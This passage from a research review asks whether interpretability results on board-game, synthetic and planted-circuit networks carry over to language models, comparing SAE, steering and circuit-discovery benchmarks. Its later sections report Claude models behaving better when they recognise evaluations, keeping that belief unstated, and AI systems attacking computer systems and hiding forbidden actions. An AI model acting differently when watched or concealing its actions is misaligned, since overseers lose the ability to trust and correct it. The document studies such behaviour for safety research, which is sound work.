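The order of the results also matters. Someone who already knows how methods behave on language models can adjust an artificial test until its results match, perhaps without meaning to. A successful prediction is stronger evidence if it was made beforehand, because it could have failed. The studies below were not designed to test such predictions, but in several cases the result with ground truth came before the one on language models.

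### Sparse autoencoders against probes

On board games, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recovered less of the position than linear probes did. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they encoded the activations at the end of the text with an SAE, kept the latents that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples (usually 16 or 128 of them), and trained a probe on those latents. The competing methods, including logistic regression, used the activations directly.

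A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will sometimes beat other methods by luck. To prevent this, the study chose a method for each task using validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the candidates improved the score on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. Adding them also gave no average benefit when examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced.

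SAE latents often generalised worse than logistic regression to new kinds of text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99 but scored only 0.64 on a French translation.

The result also depended on how strong the competing methods were. On 19.6% of 60 tasks, SAE probes that could use latents from the whole text outperformed methods that used only the last position. That share fell to 8.7% when the other methods could also use the whole text.

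These results agree with the board-game finding, but the agreement is not very surprising, because an SAE computes its latents from the activations and so can't add information that the activations lack. With enough labels, a good probe on the activations should do at least as well in any domain. SAEs also didn't help when labels were scarce, which is more informative because a few meaningful latents should then have been easier to learn from than the activations. The board-game study has no equivalent test. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest running one on board-game models, and point out that even a network's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

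They also found one case that favoured an SAE. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single SAE latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did, although the two were about equally accurate overall. Researchers can't test for this advantage on board games unless they deliberately corrupt the labels, because the rules always determine the correct labels.

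### Rankings of SAE designs

P-annealing, the training method that gradually changes an SAE's sparsity penalty, came closer to a forward test. Its board-game results appeared in 2024. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) then trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models and scored them on eight measures. On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, followed in order by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and standard.

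The board-game study by Karvonen and colleagues compared only standard and Gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing. Its results therefore don't predict how p-annealing compares with the other four designs, and ranking sixth out of seven does not by itself show a failure to transfer. The results did imply that p-annealing should beat standard training and roughly match Gated SAEs. On language models, p-annealing beat standard training on five of the eight measures, including reconstruction, and roughly matched Gated SAEs. Gated SAEs reconstructed better, as they had on chess, while p-annealing did better on feature absorption.

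Absorption occurs when a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers. A latent for words beginning with S might respond to nearly all of them but miss "short", because the latent for "short" already encodes that the word begins with S.

This is modest evidence for transfer. If the order of the three designs were random, the standard SAE would come last a third of the time. P-annealing also scored better than standard training on the usual measures for the board-game networks, so researchers could have made the same prediction without knowing the board state.

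Dictionary size is a better test of what knowing the board position adds. On the board-game networks, larger dictionaries matched more properties of the position but scored no better on the usual measures. Nearly the reverse happened on Gemma-2-2B. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction improved, but absorption got worse, and most dictionary designs became worse at removing spurious correlations.

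The board-game dictionaries had 8 or 16 times as many latents as the network had activations, which is within the Gemma dictionaries' range of about 2 to 28 times, so size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The difference in measures probably explains more of it. Coverage uses the best single latent for each property, so a larger dictionary has more chances to include a good match. Removing a spurious correlation requires switching off every latent that carries it, which is harder if a larger dictionary splits the concept into more pieces.

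The Matryoshka SAE was the strongest design in SAEBench, leading on five of the eight measures at commonly used L0 values. Its chess scores had not differed significantly from those of four other designs, so a researcher relying on the chess scores would have had no reason to choose it over those four.

Different designs did best in the two synthetic tests. In SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka did best. In the simpler test by Korznikov and colleagues, only TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, found nearly all of the equally common directions, while Matryoshka found almost none. On Gemma, however, BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK, and Matryoshka did best on most other measures. Only SynthSAEBench arranges its directions in a hierarchy, which may be why its ranking is closer to the one on language models.

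### Agreement with findings already known

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results from SynthSAEBench transfer because it reproduces five findings about SAEs on language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on SAEBench.
- Probes on SAE latents perform poorly.
- Changing L0 trades precision against recall when latents serve as detectors.
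- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

The paper cites earlier work for all five, so its authors knew what a realistic benchmark should show. This could have influenced the benchmark even if they didn't deliberately tune the settings, because people whose new benchmark contradicts well-known results usually suspect the benchmark and revise it. The agreement still makes SynthSAEBench more credible than a synthetic test that fails to reproduce the first finding, but it gives little idea of how often the benchmark would correctly predict how well a design works if nobody has tried that design on a language model.

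The SAE design that Claude found by searching on this benchmark could provide such a test, but its improvement is still unconfirmed on language models.

### Networks with random weights

SAEs recovered almost nothing of the board from networks with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found something quite different for language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each latent from text that activated it, and used the description to judge whether the words marked in other text were the ones that activated the latent.

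In many settings, these descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The scores were near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

Heap and colleagues suggest that language suits random networks better than board games do, because a word can be rare and have a meaning of its own. A random network may preserve a word such as "serendipitous" well enough for an SAE to find it. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork, however, need not be rare, and no single symbol in the game record stands for it.

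The choice of measure probably matters at least as much. SAEBench includes a similar comparison on Pythia-1B, using concepts researchers labelled in advance. SAEs on the trained model did much better than those on the random model at sparse probing and at removing spurious correlations, which agrees with the board-game result. Even without an SAE, probes on the activations were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

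Board scores test for facts that a network has to work out from many moves, whereas a written description can score well by naming a single word. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few distinct words or word fragments, even in late layers. In the trained models, latents in later layers were less tied to particular words. The Othello equivalent of a single-word latent would be one that responds to the latest move. An SAE on a random Othello network might detect that move well, and researchers could check this with the existing networks.

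### Steering strength

In traffic forecasting, predicted speed changed almost in proportion to the steering strength. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The steered model answered general instructions, and another language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

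$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the strength that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half. Prompting the model did best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than a vector computed by subtracting average activations.

Reporting the score at one chosen strength doesn't test whether the effect is proportional to strength. The overall score would be a poor measure of this because a stronger push may add more of the concept but eventually damage fluency, making the score rise and then fall. The concept grade is more like predicted speed, but three grades are too few to show whether a curve is straight.

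Some properties of text can be measured exactly. Researchers could steer a model towards longer answers and count the words, or towards French and measure the share of French words. Plotting either quantity against steering strength would give a calibration curve like the one for traffic.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether SAEs improve steering. An SAE slightly improved the traffic vector, but SAEs trailed simpler methods in AxBench, even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels. Taş and Wagner used labelled examples to find a combination of latents, whereas the SAE method in AxBench used latents with existing automatic labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label SAE features and came close to the performance of LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. The use of labelled examples may explain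 more of the disagreement than the difference between traffic and text.

### Circuit discovery

The most direct comparison is *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores the same circuit-discovery methods on a network with a known circuit and on ordinary language models. The researchers used InterpBench's approach to train a network to complete sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink, then scored each method by AUROC. GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 can also do this task, but nobody knows their true circuits, so for those models the researchers measured how well each proposed circuit reproduced the model's behaviour.

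Let $f(C_k)$ be the share of the behaviour that remains when the circuit $C_k$ keeps a fraction $k$ of the connections. The score is the average distance from full reproduction over all sizes:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The best score is zero. The methods include several versions of edge attribution patching (EAP). The replacement signal on a connection can come from a contrasting prompt, an average over prompts, or a vector that the researchers optimise to do little damage.

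| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average replacement | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| EAP, optimised replacement | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, contrasting prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
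| Information flow (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Whole components, averaged gradients | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Whole components, plain gradients | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Rank correlations calculated from these columns (tied methods share a rank) depend heavily on exact patching, which was the best method on GPT-2 and the worst on the known circuit.

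| Networks compared | All ten methods | Without exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Known circuit and Qwen-2.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Known circuit and GPT-2 | −0.08 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

When all ten methods are included, their ranking on the known circuit predicts their ranking on Qwen-2.5 better than their ranking on GPT-2 does. Without exact patching, the rankings on the two language models are more similar to each other than either is to the ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may have made its results less reliable. Ten methods are also too few for a firm conclusion, since two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.62 or stronger, positive or negative, about 6% of the time.

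Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. AUROC is based on which connections a method selects, while CMD measures behaviour after replacing the other connections' signals with those from a contrasting prompt. The researchers point out that CMD therefore favours methods that used the same kind of replacement to search for the circuit. This is probably why EAP with an average replacement ranks second on the known circuit but does poorly on GPT-2. Computing CMD on the known-circuit network would show how much of the difference is due to the measure.

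Two broader findings carry over to language models. Methods that select whole components did poorly on the known circuit and on both language models, much as probing whole components did in InterpBench. Averaging gradients over a path also usually improved on plain gradients, though not on every task.

MIB also tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Researchers take the features that supposedly encode the variable, replace their values with those from another prompt, and check whether the answer changes as expected. On science questions, averaged over Gemma-2's layers, this worked in 76% of cases for directions learned with supervision, 63% for selected neurons and 54% for selected SAE latents. This agrees with the board-game comparison between SAEs and supervised probes, and is stronger evidence because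 the experiment measures influence on the output. But the variable is a hypothesis about Gemma's computation, not a known mechanism.

### The pairs together

| Result with ground truth | On language models | Verdict | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs recover less than linear probes | Same on average over 113 tasks | Agrees, but easy to predict | Board games |
| P-annealing beats standard training and roughly matches Gated SAEs | Much the same | Agrees | Board games |
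| Larger dictionaries match more properties | Larger dictionaries suffer more absorption | Disagrees | Board games |
| Matryoshka SAEs have no clear advantage on chess | Best on five of eight measures | Disagrees | About the same time |
| Matryoshka SAEs lead on SynthSAEBench, along with four other findings | Same | Agrees | Language models |
| TopK is far ahead on simpler synthetic data | No such lead | Disagrees | Language models |
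| SAEs find little in random-weight board-game networks | True for labelled concepts but often not for written descriptions | Depends on the measure | Board games |
| Steering changes predicted speed in proportion to strength | AxBench reports one chosen strength | Untested | Traffic |
| Ranking of circuit-discovery methods | Closer on Qwen-2.5 than on GPT-2 | Mixed | Same study |
| Ranking of methods that score inputs | MIB scores components, not input words | Untested | Planted signals |

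Most results from studies of orbits, radar and fluids have no obvious counterpart in this list, because they concern how well a network follows a physical law, and ordinary text has no equivalent law.

### Whether the language-model scores are reliable

When a result fails to transfer, the fault may lie with the scores on the language model. Chanin ran SAEBench's tests five times on a single SAE, changing only the random seed. Any variation had to be noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single runs must differ by at least

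$$2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Written descriptions of latents | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with 1 latent, SAEBench's original datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
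| Damaging one probe but not related ones, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last test is so noisy that a difference almost as large as the score itself could be chance. With 500 latents switched off, the last two tests gave lower scores as SAEs trained for longer, which suggests that they don't measure SAE quality. This helps explain a result in SAEBench, where the last test gave higher scores to SAEs from a random-weight network than to those from a trained one. Karvonen and colleagues attributed that result to the random network's weaker probes, but weaker probes can't explain why scores fell during training on a single model.

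Low noise doesn't make a test valid. Korznikov and colleagues trained near-random SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, and written descriptions for one of them scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Chanin estimates that a test can reliably detect a difference of this size, but an SAE can score this high without learning many new directions.

SAEBench's tests are especially poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. On many of the measures, a different version scored best with each seed. Rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44 for a set of very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the four similar versions. So an artificial test could rank small improvements correctly, and its rankings could still appear not to carry over to language models.

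These results affect some matched pairs more than others. The finding that SAEs perform worse than probes is fairly secure, since the most reliable test in the audit uses the same 113 datasets. Matryoshka's lead is less secure because it depends partly on both tests that Chanin advises researchers to avoid. The disagreement about dictionary size depends partly on one of those tests and partly on absorption, which the audit did not cover.

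In the audit, Chanin used synthetic activations to decide which language-model tests track quality, so those tests can't provide fully independent evidence that synthetic results transfer to language models. The audit's measurements of noise and of the decline during training don't have this problem, because they come from SAEs on real language models.

Another difficulty is that SAEs trained on the same language model may learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 latents and were trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Average scores may still be stable enough to rank designs, but a finding about one latent might not hold after retraining, let alone on another model. Researchers could train two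 SAEs on an Othello model, changing only the starting weights, and check whether the shared latents are the ones that match the board.

### Differences among language models

Results also differ between language models. The circuit rankings differed between GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, and Matryoshka's advantage at removing spurious correlations on Gemma-2-2B did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because Pythia-160M, the smaller model, represents the relevant concepts less well. A board-game result may therefore carry over to one language model but not another.

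A finding can also generalise in one respect but not another. For example, two models might both develop attention heads that attend to the previous word, at a similar stage of training but in different layers. A claim that a method finds such heads is therefore more likely to transfer than advice about which layer to examine. The heads might also work with different components in each model, so a circuit that includes them could fail to transfer even if their individual function did.

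A direct test of transfer needs the same measure on both the systems with known ground truth and language models, which is rare in these studies. SAEBench dismisses the board-game scores as impossible to apply to language models. The lists of pieces and squares can't be applied to them, but the coverage formula needs only yes-or-no properties with exact labels, and text has some of these. A program can determine whether a word begins with S, whether a position is inside brackets, or how many brackets are open. The number of open brackets depends on earlier symbols, somewhat as a chess position depends on earlier moves.

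Researchers could rank SAE designs by coverage on chess and Othello, publish the ranking, and then measure coverage of simple text properties on several language models. They would need to train each design more than once to tell a failed prediction from random variation. If the ranking held, it might still not hold for concepts such as sarcasm or deception. A failure would be informative because neither the measure nor mistaken labels could easily explain it.

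## The arguments for and against testing on measurable systems first

The evidence on transfer is too limited and mixed to show whether researchers should test interpretability methods on measurable systems before using them on language models. For now, both sides rely largely on general arguments.

### Visible errors, exact measurements and cheap experiments

It makes sense to test an interpretability method on a chess network before a language model, because researchers can check the method's explanations against the board and should therefore catch more of its errors. *Not playing around* (2025), an essay in The Transmitter on toy models in neuroscience, similarly argues that it is hard to tell whether a tool gives meaningful insights into a large network that nobody yet understands. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that even when researchers know that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do badly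 on a language model, they can't find out why without the true features.

Researchers can detect some errors on language models too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates and testing them against explicit alternative accounts of the computation. One such test compares the model with a randomised copy. This control works only because the random network, like the dead salmon, is known to contain nothing to find. It would not catch a method that finds something real but describes it wrongly, as happened with the black and white labels in Othello.

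In an audit of SAE benchmarks, Chanin used a perfect SAE and others deliberately spoiled by randomising their weights or shuffling their dictionary entries. The perfect SAE's poor score exposed a fault in the test for removing spurious correlations. Researchers can't build a perfect SAE for a language model, though they can spoil one in the same ways.

Known answers also remove the need for a judge, who can be wrong about qualities such as politeness. Zhong and colleagues give a similar reason for planting rules in language models, since a planted rule supplies the exact answer for every input. One objection is that exact numbers can still measure the wrong thing. The robot arm's average speed, for example, fell while its fast movements increased. Ordinary language models also allow some exact checks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google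 DeepMind point out that a test can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do and then trying it.

Synthetic data also makes it practical to run the many small comparisons needed to improve a method. SynthSAEBench generates hundreds of thousands of activations per second on one graphics processor, and training an SAE on them takes 15 to 20 minutes. Training five designs at seven levels of sparsity, five times each, would produce 175 SAEs in about 44 to 58 hours. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that language-model benchmarks are too noisy to detect small improvements, which makes repeated runs important.

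However, repetition removes only random error. Suppose a benchmark favours one design by an amount $b$ that would not appear on language models, and the measured difference varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $n$ runs, the expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More runs shrink the second term but not the first, so with enough runs a researcher can become very confident of a difference that doesn't exist on language models.

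### When an easy failure predicts a hard one

Several researchers make a stronger claim, that a method that fails an easy case should not be trusted on a hard one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that SAE designs that fail when concepts are directions by construction "have little hope on real LLMs". Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle with planted rules are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real models. The Transmitter finds it hard to imagine why a method's problems in toy models would vanish at scale. The full argument needs three premises:

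1. The method fails in the easy case.
2. Whatever made it fail there is also present in language models.
3. Language models offer no help that the easy case lacks.

If all three hold, the method will fail on language models. Calling a case "easy" suggests the second and third premises but doesn't guarantee them, because a case can be easier overall and still be harder in a respect that matters to a particular method. For example, plain gradients did badly at finding circuits in InterpBench, probably in part because the forced training had flattened the gradients. An ordinary language model may not have that problem.

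SynthSAEBench might break the second premise by having too much overlap between directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have a similar amount, with a cosine similarity of about 0.15 between nearest neighbours, if it represented a billion features. For $N$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, the similarity is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{D}}$$

Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations per position, which gives about 0.13 for a billion features and 0.11 for a million. If the model has only a million features, the benchmark is more crowded than the model, and a design that fails on the benchmark because of crowding might do better on the model. Training might also arrange a model's features more conveniently than chance would.

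The third premise is the doubtful one in Pando's case. Pando uses arbitrary rules and fine-tunes them into the model, because a method could simply read a rule placed in the prompt. A natural decision, such as refusing a dangerous request, probably relies more on concepts the model learned during its original training. An SAE is more likely to have directions for those concepts than for a random rule about used cars.

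A failure can still be good evidence when the premises are uncertain. Suppose that 30% of methods work on language models, and that 60% of the rest fail the easy test. The table shows how much the result should change our minds, depending on how often the test wrongly fails a method that works. All the numbers are invented.

| Working methods that fail the easy test | Chance that a method works, after a failure | Chance that a method works, after a pass |
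|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 49% |
| 40% | 22% | 39% |

A failure on a fair test is nearly decisive, but a pass doesn't settle the question. Neither result changes the original 30% much if the test is peculiar.

### A possible counterexample from single neurons

The simplest way to interpret a network is to look at what makes each neuron respond. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic tried this on a small one-layer language model and scored the neurons for interpretability from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that when a network has too few neurons, each one responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers turned to SAEs to separate these things. Anyone generalizing from the small model would have expected to learn little from reading neurons in a much larger one.

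Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) reports the opposite. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also re-examined InceptionV1, an early image network with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If faults in the old design made the neurons unreadable, the older network had a difficulty that newer ones lack, and the second premise fails.

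This is only a possible counterexample, because the method changed along with the networks. Cammarata says that better tools are part of the reason, that the percentages depend on what counts as one job, and that the whole account is a working hypothesis. Network size may not matter much, since the improved image network was readable at every size across a 300-fold range. The evidence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt generalising from old designs to new ones than from small networks to large ones. None of these networks had known answers, so the original verdict of "unreadable" was a rater's opinion.

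Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) gives partial support by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts together about 1% of the time or less. This shows that neurons in a modern language model can be readable, but not that they are more readable than those in the small model of 2023. Running the new tools on the old model would help separate the two explanations, because if its neurons now looked readable, the earlier failure would have come from the tools.

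### What measured answers leave out

As the orbit studies showed, researchers can know the state of the world without knowing how the network works, so a method can pass every test in a measurable domain and still be wrong about the mechanism. This limits what a successful test can prove, but it is a poor reason to start with language models, where researchers usually don't know the state either. Researchers need only the board to check a claim that the activations contain a knight's position. For claims about mechanism, *The Pea, the Mouse and the LLM*, a commentary in defence of small-network research, recommends tasks such as Boolean formulas, where researchers can sometimes trace the whole learned computation. Even then, they may be unable to settle on one explanation, since an exhaustive search of tiny XOR networks found many that fitted perfectly.

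Researchers also tend to test methods on concepts they can measure. People mainly want to use interpretability to find things like dishonesty, which no instrument can measure, and a method that finds speed or chess pieces may not find dishonesty. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark made of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

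Games could narrow this gap a little. In the card game Cheat, players lay cards face down and state their rank, which they may lie about. A record of the cards shows which statements are false, and these are normally deliberate because players can see their own cards. Researchers could train a network on such records and measure how well a probe detects bluffing. But a bluff that the rules allow may have little in common with an assistant concealing what it has done, so a good score would be weak evidence that the probe could detect such concealment.

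Another objection is that a method that works on a small network trained on one game could fail on a language model. Language models represent a vast number of concepts and often have several routes to the same answer, and the small network may have fewer of both. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong.

Researchers can add some of the missing difficulty on purpose, as SynthSAEBench does with overlap and hierarchy. To add redundancy, they could randomly disable parts of an Othello network during training, which should encourage backups, and then check which circuit-discovery methods still work. It is also unclear how serious the crowding problem is. If Cammarata is right that superposition matters less in modern models than most researchers assumed, this objection is weaker, but SynthSAEBench is also less realistic.

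Finally, if people choose designs by their scores on a benchmark that differs from language models, some of the improvement will come from fitting those differences. The SAE design that Claude found by searching on SynthSAEBench may be an example. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the same warning about test tasks on language models, so the risk isn't unique to measurable systems. Measurable systems make it easier to search for designs, which increases the risk, but they also make it easier to test a chosen design in other settings.

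### The agendas of Google DeepMind and Anthropic

One argument against testing on measurable systems first is that researchers have limited time, and the models that concern them most have already been released. On this view, the time used to study Othello models should go to those models instead. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards present-day language models, though they give different reasons.

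In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team gives up its earlier aim of reverse-engineering networks almost completely. It now chooses problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence go well, and measures progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that should track the real goal. The post lists settings the team considers useful from several points of view, and explicitly excludes toy models, tiny language models and constructed model organisms (models trained to have a particular flaw). The team thinks these settings make it too easy to study "weird quirks that will not generalise".

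The post says there can still be great projects in these settings, but the team holds them to a higher standard because they need a convincing goal and proxy task. In footnotes, the team welcomes model organisms built to show one specific safety-relevant property, but is less keen on attempts to build a general model of a misaligned future AI. The team also doesn't ask others to stop reverse-engineering, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research the field needs. One commenter objected that researchers can rarely say in advance how a major discovery will be useful, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have done so. The post concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but argues that the field already has more than enough of it.

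Part of the team's reasoning supports testing methods where the answer is known. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved their reconstruction, but could not say what a lower reconstruction error meant. It learned more from tasks with a clear result, such as testing whether SAE probes generalise better. Advocates of testing on board games and synthetic data share this complaint about reconstruction scores, and disagree with the team mainly about where to look for a better test.

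The post's main example also shows what a measurable domain could add. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on the company's existing tests, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team considers it possible, but unlikely, that the vector contained concepts related to misalignment and so caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Such overlap can be measured in traffic forecasting, where the vector for speed pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector for type of road user. That result is a reason to check for overlap in other steering vectors, though it can't show whether the Sonnet vector had this problem.

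Anthropic's team explained its own change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main focus used to be a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey gives several reasons:

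- Safety teams need interpretability now, to understand and catch misaligned behaviour in training and in use.
- Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may miss more by reading only what a model writes.
- Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

These are reasons for urgency, not criticisms of toy or measurable systems. They count against delaying every method for a long series of artificial tests. But urgency also makes relying on a bad method more harmful, since an investigator who misreads a model's activations may blame the wrong cause. A few days of tests on synthetic data or an Othello network would delay the work very little. The argument about effort is a much stronger objection to making such systems a research programme of their own.

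### Peas, mice and toy brains

Defenders of small networks often compare them with the organisms that biologists study. *The Pea, the Mouse and the LLM* points out that Gregor Mendel discovered regularities of heredity in peas, whose traits he could isolate and count. It also describes Judah Folkman, who found drugs that cured cancer in mice. When a reporter asked what this meant for cancer research, Folkman answered that if you are a mouse with cancer, "we can probably cure you". The commentary accepts that many treatments work in mice but fail in people, and that some phenomena appear only in large networks. It argues that researchers should first learn what understanding a network involves, and then ask which principles still hold in larger networks.

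Mice and people inherited much of their biology from common ancestors, so there is reason to expect them to respond similarly to a drug. An Othello network and a language model may share an architecture and a training procedure, but they learn from different data, and what they learn is what the method has to find. Biologists also use mice because they can't run the same experiments on people. Researchers with access to a language model can copy it, disable any part and start again, so they need a substitute less.

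The comparison with medicine is weakest when researchers need to check whether results carry over. Doctors can eventually see whether a drug shrinks tumours in patients, so medicine can count how often findings in mice hold in humans. When an interpretability method works on Othello and researchers then apply it to a language model, they usually have no equivalent outcome to observe, which is part of why they use Othello in the first place.

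Neuroscience provides a closer parallel, because it also tests methods of analysis. A study described in The Transmitter used a network with one hidden neuron to show that silencing one element at a time gives an inaccurate account of how a network works. The researchers proposed silencing combinations of elements instead, and later applied this method to a model with 56 billion parameters. Testing on a tiny network thus revealed a flaw, and the remedy can run on a large model, but running it there does not show that its answers are right.

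However, toy models in neuroscience often serve a purpose other than testing methods. Beer, Barwich and Severino (2024), in *Milking a spherical cow*, note that models play many roles in science, and that neuroscience has tended to emphasise models grounded in data that make specific predictions. A toy model can clarify an idea without closely resembling a brain, but a system used to certify a measuring method has to resemble the eventual target in whatever respects affect the method. *The Transmitter* also suggests that toy models may be all neuroscience needs for very simple tasks, but this doesn't help someone who wants to understand a chat assistant.

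### Middle positions

Few researchers insist on finishing all the synthetic tests before working with a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present SynthSAEBench as a complement to language-model benchmarks, which suggests using both at once. When a design does badly on a language model, researchers can change one property of the synthetic data at a time until the same failure appears. That property is then a candidate cause to test on the language model. Using both also avoids much of the delay of finishing the synthetic tests first, but it works only if both settings use comparable measures.

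Planting known answers in language models is another compromise. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so the descriptions need an independent check. The researchers gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it. They could succeed even without the model's training data. This matters because the DeepMind team had criticised an earlier exercise of this kind, in which some investigators could find the hidden goal by searching the training documents.

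The same researchers also used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. Nobody had planted that belief, so they had to check the finding against other methods. The tool's success on the planted case makes the finding more credible, but a flaw that researchers train into a model over a short period may be easier to detect than one that develops on its own.

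The most cautious position is to use measurable domains only to reject methods. Failing a fair test is stronger evidence against a method than passing is evidence for it, and this position doesn't assume that Othello resembles language. But it can discard good methods when the test is peculiar, and reading neurons may be an example. Researchers can reduce this risk by finding out why a method failed before rejecting it. Matching Pursuit did badly on SynthSAEBench because it exploits overlap between directions, so the next step would be to measure how much its features on a language model depend on the order in which it picks them. If a method fails for a reason that seems specific to the test, as plain gradients may have done on InterpBench, it is still worth trying on a language model.
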